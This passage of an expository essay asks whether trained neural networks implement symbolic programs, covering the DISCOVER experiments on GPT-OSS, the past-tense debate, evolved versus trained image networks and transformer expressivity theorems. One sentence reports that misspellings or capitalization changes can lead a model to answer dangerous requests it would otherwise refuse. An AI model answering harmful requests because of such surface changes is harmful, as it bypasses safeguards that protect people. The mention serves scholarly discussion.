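Accuracy here means agreement with the correct answer, not with the model's normal output. On five tasks the distinction hardly matters, because GPT-OSS normally gets at least 94% right. On syllogisms it normally gets only 76% right, so it might have reached a similar score while making different mistakes. The test therefore shows that the formula preserves the model's ability to do the tasks, which is a weaker result than input-output equivalence.

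The experiment also leaves much of the computation unexplained. The formula supplies vectors for the numbers, operators and words, but the rest of the network still has to produce an answer from them. McCoy and colleagues claim only that the network's vectors have the structure that tensor products would give them, not that the network calculates tensor products. The experiment also doesn't show whether GPT-OSS multiplies by the rules taught at school.

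### Editing one part at a time

A symbol structure has parts that one can change separately. If a network's vectors are sums of filler-role pairs, subtracting one pair and adding another should produce the behaviour that goes with the new structure. This edit is a causal intervention like the one on the XOR network, but it changes every number in the vector slightly instead of overwriting a single unit.

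Given -2 + 3 * -4, GPT-OSS should answer -14. McCoy and colleagues subtracted the formula's vector for "3 as the second number", added the one for "8 as the second number", and checked whether the model answered -34. They made this change at every token and layer where the formula predicted a trace of the 3. Other edits kept the filler but changed its role, for example by moving an adjective from the object of a sentence to its subject.

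| Edit | Success |
|---|---|
| Replace a number in an arithmetic expression | 97.8% |
| Swap two numbers | 97.8% |
| Move a letter from one Python list to another | 95.0% |
| Move an adjective | 98.0% |
| Move a phrase such as "near the actor" | 89.2% |
| Move a clause such as "who helped the doctor" | 95.8% |

Across 31 kinds of edit, with 100 trials of each, the average success rate was 90.3%. Most of the examples in the table scored higher, so other edits must have scored lower. Changing only the vectors of the edited tokens replaced fillers almost as well, but changed roles successfully much less often. Information about which word is present thus seems to be stored mostly in that word's vectors, while information about how the words fit together is spread across the sentence.

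An adjective has a place in the order of the words as well as in the grammar, and an edit might work by changing only the former. To find out, McCoy and colleagues compared two sentences:

- The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
- The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.

In both sentences, "popular" is the fifth word, and moving it in front of "librarian" makes it the eighth. Grammatically, though, the first move takes it out of a phrase describing the subject and into the object, while the second takes it out of the object and into a phrase describing the object. If the edits changed only word order, the vector for one move would work equally well for the other.

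Edits that matched the grammar succeeded between 94% and 100% of the time. Mismatched edits succeeded at most 7% of the time for phrases like "behind the tutor", but up to 61% of the time for clauses like "who the professor stops". McCoy and colleagues conclude that the edits are sensitive to grammatical structure, and the evidence for this is very strong for the phrases. For the clauses, the high success rates of some mismatched edits suggest a mixture of grammar and word order, which a program with one clean set of roles would not show.

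### Pairs left out of the fit

A sceptic could still say that the formula is only a disguised list. If the filler and role vectors are long enough, the fit can assign an unrelated vector to each pair, even to "cats as subject" and "cats as object". The way to check, as in Evans's test, is to try a combination that a list could not contain.

McCoy and colleagues therefore withheld some pairs when they fitted the formula. For example, they might leave out C in third place but include C in other places and other letters in third place. The network's own training included the withheld pairs. The formula can predict the network's vector for "C in third place" if that vector combines something common to all Cs with something common to all third places, but not if the network stores each pair separately. McCoy and colleagues checked this reasoning on artificial networks whose workings they knew,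 and the formula predicted withheld pairs only when the network combined fillers and roles systematically.

They compared the results with a demanding chance baseline, which assumes that a formula places all the familiar letters correctly and guesses only the order of the `n` letters whose pairs it has never seen. The probability of guessing correctly is 1/`n!`, or one half for two letters and one sixth for three.

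Nearly all the small networks and all seven language models beat this standard when several pairs were missing, although in some models the first layer did not. To achieve this, the formula needed a penalty for using more dimensions than necessary. With five pairs missing, its accuracy on the full-stop vectors of three language models was 0% without the penalty and between 86% and 90% with it. The penalty can't create regularities that the network lacks, but the contrast shows that a formula can easily reproduce familiar cases without capturing any regularity.

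Arithmetic was the exception among the six GPT-OSS tasks. In the trials that the researchers used to set the strength of the penalty, accuracy with two missing pairs was 43%, slightly worse than the 50% expected from guessing. The other five tasks scored between 94% and 100%. Arithmetic may have scored low because the formula had few examples to learn from, since there are only ten digits and the researchers withheld three of them from each position. But the low score may also mean that GPT-OSS represents "4 as the first number" and "4 as the second number" in ways that have little in common.

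The arithmetic results are weaker evidence than they appear. The small accuracy gap and the successful edits could both come from a formula with a separate learned vector for each digit in each position. Elementary arithmetic is also where a programmer would most expect a variable that treats every number alike.

### What the imperfections can mean

McCoy and colleagues think their results favour Smolensky's view over both of its rivals. They argue that the formula works too well for symbols to be only a loose summary of the networks from outside, but not well enough for the networks to be exact symbol systems.

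Edits to GPT-OSS succeed 90.3% of the time, but the failures may be due to the formula rather than the network. The researchers chose the roles themselves and used the same ones at every layer, an assumption they admit may be flawed. A network with exact symbols in slightly different roles could produce the same score. The score could also make the network's symbols look more exact than they are, because it is based on the model's text output, and a somewhat inaccurate vector can still produce the right word. The figure therefore measures how well this description works, but is weak evidence of how exact the network's symbols are.

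The other reason is a surprising result from the full-stop experiment. The decoder had trained only on real vectors, but it did better with the formula's. For the longer sentences, it reconstructed 71% correctly from the real vectors in GPT-OSS's middle layer and 96% from the formula's vectors. McCoy and colleagues' explanation is that the real vectors contain the symbol structure in a noisy form, and that the decoder learned to rely on this structure, which the formula supplied without the noise.

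The first part of this explanation is convincing. If the structure were an artefact of the fitting, a decoder that had never encountered the formula should not do better with it. But it does not follow that the network's vectors are imperfect versions of an exact structure. The formula receives the correct words and positions as input, so it can restore a word that the real vector has lost. It also averages away everything in the real vectors that words and positions don't predict.

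The part of the vector that the formula leaves out may not be noise to the language model. The vector for a full stop also has to help the model predict the next sentence, and the information needed for that could interfere with a decoder that only reconstructs the sentence just finished. The vector might then hold a fairly exact symbol structure plus something else. A defender of the implementation view could accept this, since a computer's memory also holds more than one thing at a time. To decide between the two readings, researchers would have to test whether the model uses what is left after subtracting the formula.

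The six tasks indirectly test whether noise in the model's vectors caused its mistakes. If it did, clean vectors should make GPT-OSS itself more accurate, as they did for the decoder. GPT-OSS normally gets 24% of the syllogisms wrong, which left plenty of room for improvement, yet replacing its vectors changed its accuracy by no more than 2.36 points. Most of these mistakes must have another source, probably in what the model does with its representations of the premises. On this evidence, clean vectors seem to help only the separate decoder.

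McCoy and colleagues leave open whether the deviations are noise, but they suspect that some are useful and let a network combine strict rules with the looser statistical associations that ordinary language requires. Their experiments could hardly detect this, because the researchers chose tasks that a simple symbolic program could perform perfectly, and fillers and roles that suited those tasks. Symbol structures were more likely to appear in these tasks than in a conversation or a summary of a novel, where no known symbolic program performs as well as a neural network.

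### Structured vectors and new combinations

Networks often fail on new combinations of known words and roles, though they might be expected to handle any such combination if they store "the doctor" and "subject" as separate ingredients. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks learned to translate English sentences into representations of their meaning. Networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it appeared as the object. Goodale and Mascarenhas found similar gaps in Lake and Baroni's transformer.

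McCoy and colleagues suggest that training may give vectors a regular structure only for combinations that occur in the training data. They illustrate this with word2vec, an older system that learns and stores one vector for each word. Its vectors are known for a rough arithmetic in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" comes close to "queen", though later researchers have questioned how well this holds. Even if it held perfectly, a system trained without the word "queen" would have no sensible vector for it, because the pattern comes from training moving each vector into place separately, and the system never calculates "queen" from the other three.

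A transformer is not a table of this kind, and nobody has shown that its vectors for whole sentences arise in the same way. But the withheld-pair test can't rule out that they do, because the network had already trained on the pairs withheld from the formula. DISCOVER finds that the finished vectors often look like the output of the kind of mechanism Fodor and Pylyshyn asked for, but it does not examine how the network builds them.

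## The view that learned networks are a different kind of thing from programs

On the difference view, a network can follow a rule even if nothing inside it resembles the rule. The psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland, in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), used a honeycomb to explain how a network might follow the rules of English without containing them. A rule can describe the honeycomb's regular pattern, but nothing in the wax contains that rule. The pattern arises because balls of wax press against each other. Smolensky, by contrast, expected a network's internal states to come close to symbol structures.

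### Past tenses without a stored rule

Children learning English often say "came" at first, then "comed" or "camed", and eventually "came" again. In the middle stage they also add "-ed" to invented verbs, so "rick" becomes "ricked". Many researchers saw this as strong evidence that children discover a rule and at first apply it too widely. Rumelhart and McClelland tried to reproduce the pattern with a network that had no hidden layer, and explained the principle with a simplified version.

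The toy network has eight input units and eight output units. Every input turns on three units: one from 1 to 3, one from 4 to 6, and either 7 or 8. In regular cases, the output is the same except that 7 and 8 are swapped, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The only exception is 1-4-7, which stays the same.

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on the exception and one regular pair, until it got each output unit right nearly 90% of the time. When they added the other 16 inputs, the network began to treat the exception as regular, much as a child says "comed". After 500 passes through all 18 inputs, it got the regular pairs and the exception right nearly every time.

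An example with simpler weights than the ones they obtained shows how this is possible. In this example, output unit 7 switches on when its weighted inputs add up to more than zero. Its weights are 2 each from input units 1 and 4, -3 from unit 7, 1 from unit 8 and 0 from the rest.

| Active inputs | Sum | Output unit 7 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 8 | 1 | on | regular |
| 2, 5, 7 | -3 | off | regular |
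| 1, 5, 7 | 2 - 3 = -1 | off | regular |
| 2, 4, 7 | 2 - 3 = -1 | off | regular |
| 1, 4, 7 | 2 + 2 - 3 = 1 | on | exception |

Units 1 and 4 together can outweigh unit 7, but neither can alone, so no single weight stores the exception. The same weights with opposite signs work for output unit 8, and the other six output units only copy their inputs. A program could do the same job by checking for 1-4-7 and otherwise swapping 7 and 8. The network and the program give the same outputs for all 18 inputs, but the network has no separate step that checks for the exception.

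The full model had 460 input units and 460 output units, connected by 211,600 weights. Each unit stood for a combination of features of three neighbouring sounds. Rumelhart and McClelland trained the model on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and after ten passes added 410 others, most of them regular. The model then got worse at the common irregular verbs, and for about 20 passes it favoured regularized forms such as "gived" over the correct ones. By the 200th pass it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child doesn't have to work out what the rules are, or even that there are any.

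The fall was sudden because the researchers added 410 verbs at once. They admitted that this exaggerated the change in a child's experience, but pointed out that children's vocabularies do grow explosively at some point.

### The objections of Pinker and Prince

Pinker and Prince, in *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), called the difference view "eliminative connectionism." If it were right, there would be no principled way to match parts of the network with steps of a program. No stage of learning would correspond to acquiring one component of the program, and no kind of damage would remove just one component. Being unable to point to a rule among the weights is not enough to establish the view, because nobody can point to one in the circuit diagram of a computer that proves theorems, either.

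Pinker and Prince then listed eight faults in the model itself, beginning with its inability to represent certain words. The model records which triples of sounds a word contains, but not how often each one occurs. If we use letters in place of sounds, "banana" and the invented word "bananana" contain exactly the same triples, so the model could not distinguish them. Pinker and Prince also objected that the model could learn rules found in no human language, and so didn't explain why languages have the rules they do. They blamed many of the faults on connectionist architecture in general, but the problem with "bananana" comes from how this model encodes sounds. A transformer doesn't have this problem, because it keeps a separate vector for each position.

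Invented verbs pose a more lasting difficulty. People extend irregular patterns only to verbs that sound like existing irregular verbs. They accept "splung" as the past tense of "spling", which resembles "cling", but not "nust" as the past tense of "nist". But they add "-ed" to "ploamph", which sounds like no English verb, as readily as to "plip". Rumelhart and McClelland's model relied heavily on similarity for both kinds of verb. The human pattern suggests that people use a rule that applies regardless of a verb's sound, plus an associative memory for the exceptions.

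That division has its own problem, because exceptions come in degrees. Seidenberg and Plaut describe the past tense as "quasiregular", with some irregular forms much closer to the main pattern than others. "Kept" ends in the same sound as "walked", while "went" shares no sounds with "go". It is odd that so many exceptions partly follow the rule if a separate mechanism produces them.

Competitions between programs and networks did not settle the dispute. In 1994, *Learning the Past Tense of English Verbs* presented a symbolic program that learned decision trees and beat networks on verbs it was not trained on. A better network then beat the program. In any case, Pinker and Prince wanted to know how people form the past tense, and they denied ever claiming that such networks couldn't learn it in principle.

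In 2010 McClelland and several colleagues still called symbolic theories useful but often misleading approximations. Calling them misleading goes beyond Smolensky's view, since a theory may predict behaviour well and still lead researchers to look for internal parts that don't exist.

### Symbols in the problem but not in the solution

Griffiths and colleagues make a related argument from language models, which cover nearly all of grammar rather than the small part covered by the past-tense model. Researchers used to infer that the mind manipulates symbols because people can combine familiar elements in new ways, produce endless new structures, and learn from a few examples. Networks without a built-in symbol system can now do these things to a considerable degree, so these abilities alone are no longer evidence of symbols.

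For the first ability, they point to requests that combine things unlikely to have occurred together in training, such as a Shakespearean poem that proves there are infinitely many prime numbers. They also report that models that process both images and text do about as well as people at checking whether a picture matches a complex description. But language models can be inconsistent in ways a symbol system would not be. A misspelling or a change in capitalization can lead a model to answer a dangerous request it would otherwise refuse.

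One piece of evidence for the second ability is that about 67% of the sentences that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, generated had a grammatical structure that no sentence in its training data shared. Mistakes could also produce new structures, but these sentences were generally grammatical. However, networks often fail on inputs much longer than those in training. Griffiths and colleagues reply that people also fail on deeply nested sentences, which linguists attribute to limited memory rather than a missing rule.

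Networks differ most from people in how they learn. A learner shown that "1, 2 -> 3" is valid might guess "3, 4 -> 5" or "3, 4 -> 3", depending on its biases. People's biases let them learn a language from an estimated 10 to 100 million words, while language models train on trillions and do less well when limited to a human amount. Networks can acquire some biases through practice, as Lake and Baroni's transformer did. For example, a network that practises on many categories defined by shape should come to expect a new category to depend on shape too.

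This argument removes a reason to believe in symbols, but it doesn't show that the networks lack them. Fodor and Pylyshyn could still say that a network with these abilities must have implemented a symbol system. Griffiths and colleagues accept that research into the networks' internal workings might show this. They cite components of language models that copy text largely regardless of its content, which is what a rule over variables does.

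Griffiths and colleagues note that modern networks show symbolic abilities only after training on the products of symbol systems, such as language, computer code and mathematics. Networks trained on the amount of language a child receives, or on first-person video, do not yet have strong symbolic abilities. This is why the researchers still use symbol systems to describe the problem that a language model solves.

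Rothschild (2025) argues in *Language and Thought* that only AI systems with extensive training on language reason well across many subjects, because language leaves out most of the detail in a situation and keeps what matters. Thirty seconds of low-quality video takes up about as much storage as the whole of *War and Peace*. On this account, a network owes much of its success to language, which is symbolic, even though the network itself has no symbolic machinery.

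The distinction between the problem and the solution becomes even less clear when a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each word it writes becomes part of its input, so some of its intermediate steps are discrete symbols. Even if no program resembles the process that produces each word, the sequence of words is part of how the model solves the problem.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

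Similar behaviour can come from different processes, so *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares the internal workings of two networks that behave alike. Each network draws a single picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and returning the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel reveals its complete behaviour. Each hidden unit's activations across all the pixels also form a picture, so researchers can see how the image takes shape layer by layer.

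The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. Visitors chose favourites from 15 pictures, and the software made the next generation by randomly altering and combining the networks that drew those favourites. The networks began small and gradually gained units and connections. One line of descent produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted it into an ordinary layered network that performs exactly the same computation. They then gave a network of the same design random weights and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull, and the two pictures look identical.

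In the evolved network, the left and right halves match from an early layer onwards, and different units correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units show an irregular patchwork, and the halves match only in the final output. Kumar and colleagues call this a "fractured entangled representation", fractured because the network handles one regularity, such as the symmetry of the skull, in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because features that should be independent affect each other. They compare it to software with the same logic pasted into many files.

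Next, Kumar and colleagues varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. Changing some weights in the evolved skull network opened the mouth or made the skull wink. In an evolved network that draws an apple, changing one weight swings the stem from side to side. In the trained skull network, changing any weight just distorted the picture. They chose the best examples from each network and published the complete set.

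The trained network might still be well organized in a way that single units don't reveal. In a tensor product representation, for example, each part of a structure is spread over many numbers. To test for this kind of organization, Kumar and colleagues redescribed each layer by the main directions in which its activations varied, but the trained network looked only slightly more orderly. They also changed weights along random directions, and again only the evolved network produced meaningful variations. These results make hidden order unlikely, but Kumar and colleagues didn't search for the best-fitting structure, as is done in DISCOVER.

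The experiment supports the view that learned networks differ from programs, but it also shows that a network can be organized like a program. Both systems are neural networks with the same architecture and nearly identical outputs, yet one resembles a well-organized program much more than the other. The question then becomes whether training produces that kind of organization.

### From one picture to a language model

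Changing a weight produces a different network, so the experiment shows how easy the two networks are to modify. It is not evidence of a flaw in the skull that the trained one draws. Kumar and colleagues care about modification because learning consists of changing weights. They expect fractured networks to have difficulty learning new things and to generalize badly where training data are sparse, but the experiment tests neither prediction.

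The evolved network also inherited its symmetry from ancestors that were symmetric long before any of them resembled a skull. The trained network had only one picture to copy, and drawing both halves in the same way would not have reduced its error. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a network trained on many skulls might learn to represent their symmetry. They also don't blame gradient descent alone. When researchers in an earlier study evolved networks towards a fixed target picture, without people choosing pictures along the way, those networks had far more units and connections than the originals.

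For large models, much of the evidence for this view comes from behaviour. In all three attempts at each question, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly counted three pencils, two pens and four erasers as nine things but counted three chickens, two ducks and four geese as ten. Kumar and colleagues conclude that it used different procedures for stationery and animals. But a single adding procedure could make the same mistake if the rest of the network passed it the wrong numbers.

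GPT-4 got these sums right. Kumar and colleagues say this could mean either that it had acquired one general procedure or that its training had covered more cases. Correct answers can't show which is true, just as the perfect skull didn't show the disorder inside the network that produced it. The evidence has to come from inside large models, and Kumar and colleagues cite some, including signs that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics.

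### Training that produces more order

Two studies from 2026 suggest that gradient descent can do better, even on single pictures. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others in the same layer, then retrained the rest. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical parts. Three standard methods that kept the same number of weights did not produce such parts. The number of layers also had to suit the picture.

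To measure organization, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and used an AI model to check whether the picture still showed the same object. Their score is the proportion of weights that passed this check. It slightly overstates organization, because a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes.

Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, who include two members of the skull team, changed what the training rewards. A second, smaller network squeezes the main network's activations into a few numbers and tries to reconstruct them. Training then minimizes

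`task error + strength × reconstruction error`

so the main network does better if its activations follow a pattern that the small one can capture. This produced more regular hidden units in a network that draws a butterfly, but not from every random starting point.

They also tested the method on division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around after 96. Here 1 divided by 2 is 49, because 2 times 49 is 98, which wraps around to 1. A small transformer trained on half of the 9,312 possible problems soon gets those right but fails on nearly all the others for a long time. With weight decay, a standard technique that keeps weights small, it typically took 98,000 training steps to reach 99% accuracy on the unseen half. The most effective version of the new method cut this to 8,000.

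The faster learning suggests that orderly activations help a network generalize. But all eight transformers trained with weight decay alone also solved the unseen problems, and the one Sheppard and colleagues illustrate gradually developed highly regular activations. Ordinary training can therefore produce order when thousands of examples follow one rule, but training on a single skull does much less to push a network toward a rule.

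### The argument over inscrutable matrices

For people who worry about the dangers of advanced AI, the difference between learned networks and programs is a practical complaint. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on those dangers, objects that modern AI systems are "giant inscrutable matrices", meaning huge tables of weights that nobody understands. In 2023 the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn replied that matrices may be easier to study than the alternatives.

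Both could be right, since Yudkowsky describes the current state of knowledge and 1a3orn compares possible designs. Sheppard and colleagues still call the representations inside neural networks "largely opaque", though they mention Cammarata's 2026 suggestion that these are easier to understand than people had thought.

The skull experiment gives each side some support. It shows that there can be a more understandable network than the one training finds. But the original evolved network had irregular wiring, with connections that skipped layers, and Kumar and colleagues had to convert it into layers of matrices to compare it with the trained one. An advantage of matrices is that the same few operations recur in every layer, so a technique for reading or overwriting activations in one layer usually works in the others.

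A symbolic program with the abilities of a language model would also have to store an enormous amount of knowledge. Each of its rules might be readable, but a person couldn't read billions of them, any more than they could read billions of weights. Nobody has written such a program, so we can't yet compare one with a network's weight matrices.

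## What can be proved about translating networks into programs and back

Any network has a program that matches it exactly, since the code that runs it is such a program. Conversely, a network can match a program exactly if one limits the inputs or allows unlimited precision. Mathematicians have proved several theorems of this kind since the late 1980s. The theorems differ in which inputs they cover and how long the translation is, and most do not establish whether training would find the translation.

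### Approximating a function within a range

The universal approximation theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer and a continuous, non-polynomial activation function such as ReLU. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any margin of error above zero, some network of this kind with enough units stays within that margin of the function over the whole range.

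For example, `0.5*relu(x) + relu(x-0.5)` approximates the square of x between 0 and 1. Its graph there is two straight lines that meet at x = 0.5. It is exact at 0, 0.5 and 1, and its error never exceeds 0.0625. Using four lines cuts the largest error to a quarter of that, and using more can make it as small as one likes.

The theorem doesn't cover inputs outside the range. At 10, this network gives 14.5, while the program `x*x` gives 100. Adding more evenly spaced lines between 0 and 1 raises the network's output at 10 towards 19 but never past it, because the last line continues unchanged beyond 1. The output of every ReLU network with a single input follows a straight line once the input is large enough, so no such network of any size matches `x*x` everywhere.

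"With enough units" can also mean a huge number of them. *Deep learning as program synthesis*, a 2026 essay on why neural networks succeed, points out that the number of units needed for an arbitrary function grows exponentially with the number of inputs. If ten points along each input give tolerable accuracy, two inputs need a grid of 100 points and 20 inputs need 10^20. A one-megapixel image has about a million inputs. The network in the theorem is in effect a lookup table that interpolates between its entries, and the theorem doesn't establish whether gradient descent would find its weights.

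Functions that have short programs need much smaller networks. A Boolean circuit combines bits with "and", "or" and "not" gates, and small pieces of a network can do the same. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then `relu(a+b-1)` computes "a and b", `1 - relu(1-a-b)` computes "a or b", and `1-a` computes "not a". Copying a circuit gate by gate therefore produces a network about as large as the circuit. But a circuit has a fixed number of inputs, so a program that adds numbers of any length corresponds to a family of circuits, one for each length.

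### A memory inside one activation

Recurrent networks can process inputs of any length because they use the same weights at every step. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that such a network can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory. A network with fewer than a thousand units can simulate a universal machine, which can run any program. The number of units stays fixed while the machine's memory can grow without limit, so the network has to store the memory in the digits of its activations.

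Suppose the memory is a stack of bits, where the machine can only reach the top one. We can encode the stack as a fraction in base 4 by writing each 0 as the digit 1 and each 1 as the digit 3. A stack with 1 on top of 0 is then 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16.

- To put a 0 on top, divide by 4 and add 1/4, which gives 29/64.
- To read the top bit, multiply by 4, subtract 2 and clip the result to between 0 and 1. For 29/64 this gives 0, and for 13/16 it gives 1.
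- To remove the 0 again, multiply by 4 and subtract its digit, 1, which brings back 13/16.

These steps need only weighted sums and clipping, which the units can do. But each stored bit takes up two binary digits, so an activation with 16 binary digits after the point can hold a stack of at most eight bits. A network with fixed precision has only finitely many states, so it cannot check whether an arbitrarily long row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing ones.

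Physical computers also have finite memory, but their owners can add more without rewriting the programs. Similarly, one could run Siegelmann and Sontag's weights at higher precision. The bigger difference from a trained network is that they designed the weights by hand. The design tolerates little error, since every removal from the stack multiplies an existing error by 4, and their proof gives no reason to expect gradient descent to find anything like it.

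### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer processes all the tokens of a text together in a fixed number of layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) showed in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers* that this limits it to a certain class of computations.

In a log-precision transformer, the precision of the activations grows with the logarithm of the input's length, so doubling the length adds only a constant number of bits. With fixed precision, a transformer cannot spread its attention evenly over a very long text, because each token's share rounds to zero. By one estimate, this happens at around 100 million tokens in a standard 16-bit format and at around 2,000 in an 8-bit format.

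For every such transformer that gives yes-or-no answers, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that there is a sentence of formal logic that gives the same answer for every input of every length. The sentence can mention tokens and their positions, and combine conditions with "and", "or" and "not". It can also state that a condition holds at some position, at every position, or at half or more of the positions. The last of these is a majority quantifier. Three conditions are enough to recognize a text that consists of some a's followed by the same number of b's:

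1. At least half the positions contain an a.
2. At least half the positions contain a b.
3. No b comes before an a.

The text "aaaabbbb" passes, while "aaabbbbb" fails the first condition and "baaaabbb" fails the third. According to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), logic without the majority quantifier covers hard-attention transformers, whose attention selects positions instead of blending them, but not transformers with ordinary attention.

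The proof uses threshold circuits, whose gates output 1 when enough of their inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal show that such a circuit can carry out each component of a transformer, including attention, in a fixed number of steps. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can therefore be translated into a circuit whose depth stays the same as the text gets longer, while its number of gates grows only polynomially. Complexity theorists call the class of problems that these circuits solve TC0. An equivalence known since 1990 then turns the circuits into logical sentences.

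Extra width adds gates to the circuit but no depth. The result even covers transformers whose weights grow in number and precision with the length of the input, as long as a simple enough procedure generates them. TC0 includes matching brackets, adding a long list of numbers, and long multiplication and division, but some problems that are very easy for a program probably lie outside it.

A ball is hidden under one of five cups, which are then swapped according to a list. A program can track the ball by storing its position and updating it after each swap. For lists of any length, this problem is as hard as any in the complexity class NC1. Complexity theorists have long believed that NC1 is larger than TC0, a class that contains every problem a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve in one pass. If they are right, no such transformer, however wide, can give the ball's final position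 for every list in one pass.

Merrill and Sabharwal also give a limit that doesn't depend on this belief. A table of 0s and 1s can show which workers can do which of an equal number of jobs, and its "permanent" is the number of ways to give every worker a different job they can do. Their transformers cannot compute it for tables of every size. This does little to separate transformers from ordinary programs, because nobody knows a fast program for the permanent either. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that in November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that circuits made of additions and multiplications need more than polynomially many gates to compute it. He also mentions that the two companies had recently refuted another well-known conjecture about hard problems, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so limits that depend on unproved beliefs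 deserve some caution.

### Where the loop can come from

The program for the cups has a loop that runs once for each swap. A wide layer can do many things at once, but the number of layers sets how many steps the network can do one after another, so width alone doesn't give the network a loop.

A transformer can gain a loop by writing out its reasoning, because each token it generates becomes part of its next input. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their proof no longer works in this case. In the cups example, the model can use the text as memory by writing down the ball's position after each swap, so each new step depends only on the last position and the next swap. Merrill and Sabharwal later proved that transformers allowed a polynomial number of written steps can solve exactly the problems that ordinary programs solve in polynomial time.

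More layers can also help. A network can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs instead of following them in order. Each round halves the number of rearrangements left, so 1,024 swaps become a single rearrangement after ten rounds. The number of layers therefore needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of swaps.

This greatly weakens the limit in practice. A million swaps need 20 rounds, and many language models have more layers than that. In principle, such a model might handle every list it is given in practice without writing out steps, and this wouldn't contradict the theorem. But each layer of a standard transformer has its own weights, so the model would have to learn the same combining step separately for each round, whereas a program needs to include it only once. Training on short lists would not teach the model the later rounds.

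### Turning a ReLU network into a decision tree

The translation from networks to programs is easiest to see with ReLU. Once we know which units are passing on their sums and which are outputting zero, the rest of the network is just one weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. A program can therefore check the units one by one and then apply the right formula. For the XOR network `relu(a+b) - 2*relu(a+b-1)`, the result is a small decision tree:

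```
if a + b <= 0:       output 0
else if a + b <= 1:  output a + b
else:                output 2 - (a + b)
```

The second unit cannot be on while the first is off, so only three of the four on/off combinations can occur, and the program has one branch for each. Unlike the comparison `a != b`, this program gives the same output as the network on every input.

With n hidden units, the tree can have up to 2^n branches. Geometry sometimes lowers this limit. With two inputs and one hidden layer, ten units correspond to ten lines across a plane, which divide it into at most 56 regions, so the tree needs at most 56 branches instead of 1,024. But a layer with 300 units and at least as many inputs can require all 2^300 branches, or about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

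Depth can produce many branches from very few units. Consider this pair of units:

`fold(x) = 2*relu(x) - 4*relu(x-0.5)`

Two ReLU units can compute a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding the output through a second such pair gives two peaks, and a third pair gives four. After ten pairs, the network has 20 units and its graph has 1,024 straight pieces. A decision tree needs a branch for each piece, and a network with a single hidden layer would need at least 1,023 units.

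But a very short program also computes this function, by applying `fold` ten times. The tree is gigantic because it can't express the repetition, so its size doesn't show that a network has no short program. To get a program much shorter than the weights, one has to find this kind of regularity in them.

Attention is not piecewise linear, so this method does not convert transformers into trees. Merrill and Sabharwal instead proved that transformers can be translated exactly into a logic, and later work translates them exactly into a dialect of RASP, a small programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal think their result challenges a rigid division between symbolic and neural models, and propose their logic as a language for programs extracted from transformers.

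The existence of a translation only weakly supports that challenge, because the proof simulates every component of the network, so the information in the weights has to reappear in the sentence. Similarly, their theorem implies that for any transformer they consider and any input, the transformer's answer is one binary digit of the result of dividing one whole number by another. All the difficulty is then in constructing those two numbers.

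### Why most things have no short description

A counting argument shows that short descriptions must be rare. There are 2^n strings of n bits. The number of possible descriptions that are at least 10 bits shorter is

`1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(n-10) = 2^(n-9) - 1`

Each description can stand for only one string, so in any description language, fewer than one string in 512 has a description at least 10 bits shorter than itself. The argument also applies to behaviour, because a yes-or-no function of ten binary inputs can be written as a table of 1,024 bits. Fewer than one such function in 512 has a program at least 10 bits shorter than its table.

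Seiller proves a similar theorem about algorithms. He calls an algorithm succinct if its size is at most `f(n)`, where n is the size of the program that implements it and `f` grows more slowly than n. If `f` is the square root, for example, a succinct algorithm for a program of a million symbols has at most a thousand symbols. For any such `f`, the proportion of programs of size n that have a succinct algorithm tends to zero as n grows.

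The theorem needs a fixed procedure for turning the algorithm back into the program, a condition that Seiller mentions only in passing. Without it, every program would have a succinct algorithm consisting of the single step "do what this program does". The condition prevents this by fixing in advance what counts as a basic step. People who disagree about whether a network has a short algorithm may therefore be disagreeing about which basic steps to allow.

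Seiller applies the theorem to neural networks. A network's list of matrices formally counts as an algorithm, but he thinks it isn't abstract enough to explain anything. He argues that we shouldn't expect generic settings of the weights to have a succinct algorithm either.

Different weights can compute the same function. For example, reordering the 1,000 units of a hidden layer doesn't change the function as long as their connections move with them, so a description of the network can leave out the order. This saves about 8,500 bits. If the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, its two million weights take up 32 million bits at 16 bits each, so the saving is less than 0.03%.

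### Trained networks are not random draws

Theorems about most programs may not hold for the particular ones that training produces. Seiller leaves open whether trained networks have succinct algorithms, but suggests that if they do, it should be possible to describe those algorithms from the training data alone.

Trained networks that are exceptions to the counting argument are easy to find. For example, the training code, the random seed and the rule that generates the problems are enough to specify the small transformers that learned division modulo 97. That description is far shorter than the weights, but it describes how to recreate the network without explaining how it divides, so a short description needn't be a readable algorithm.

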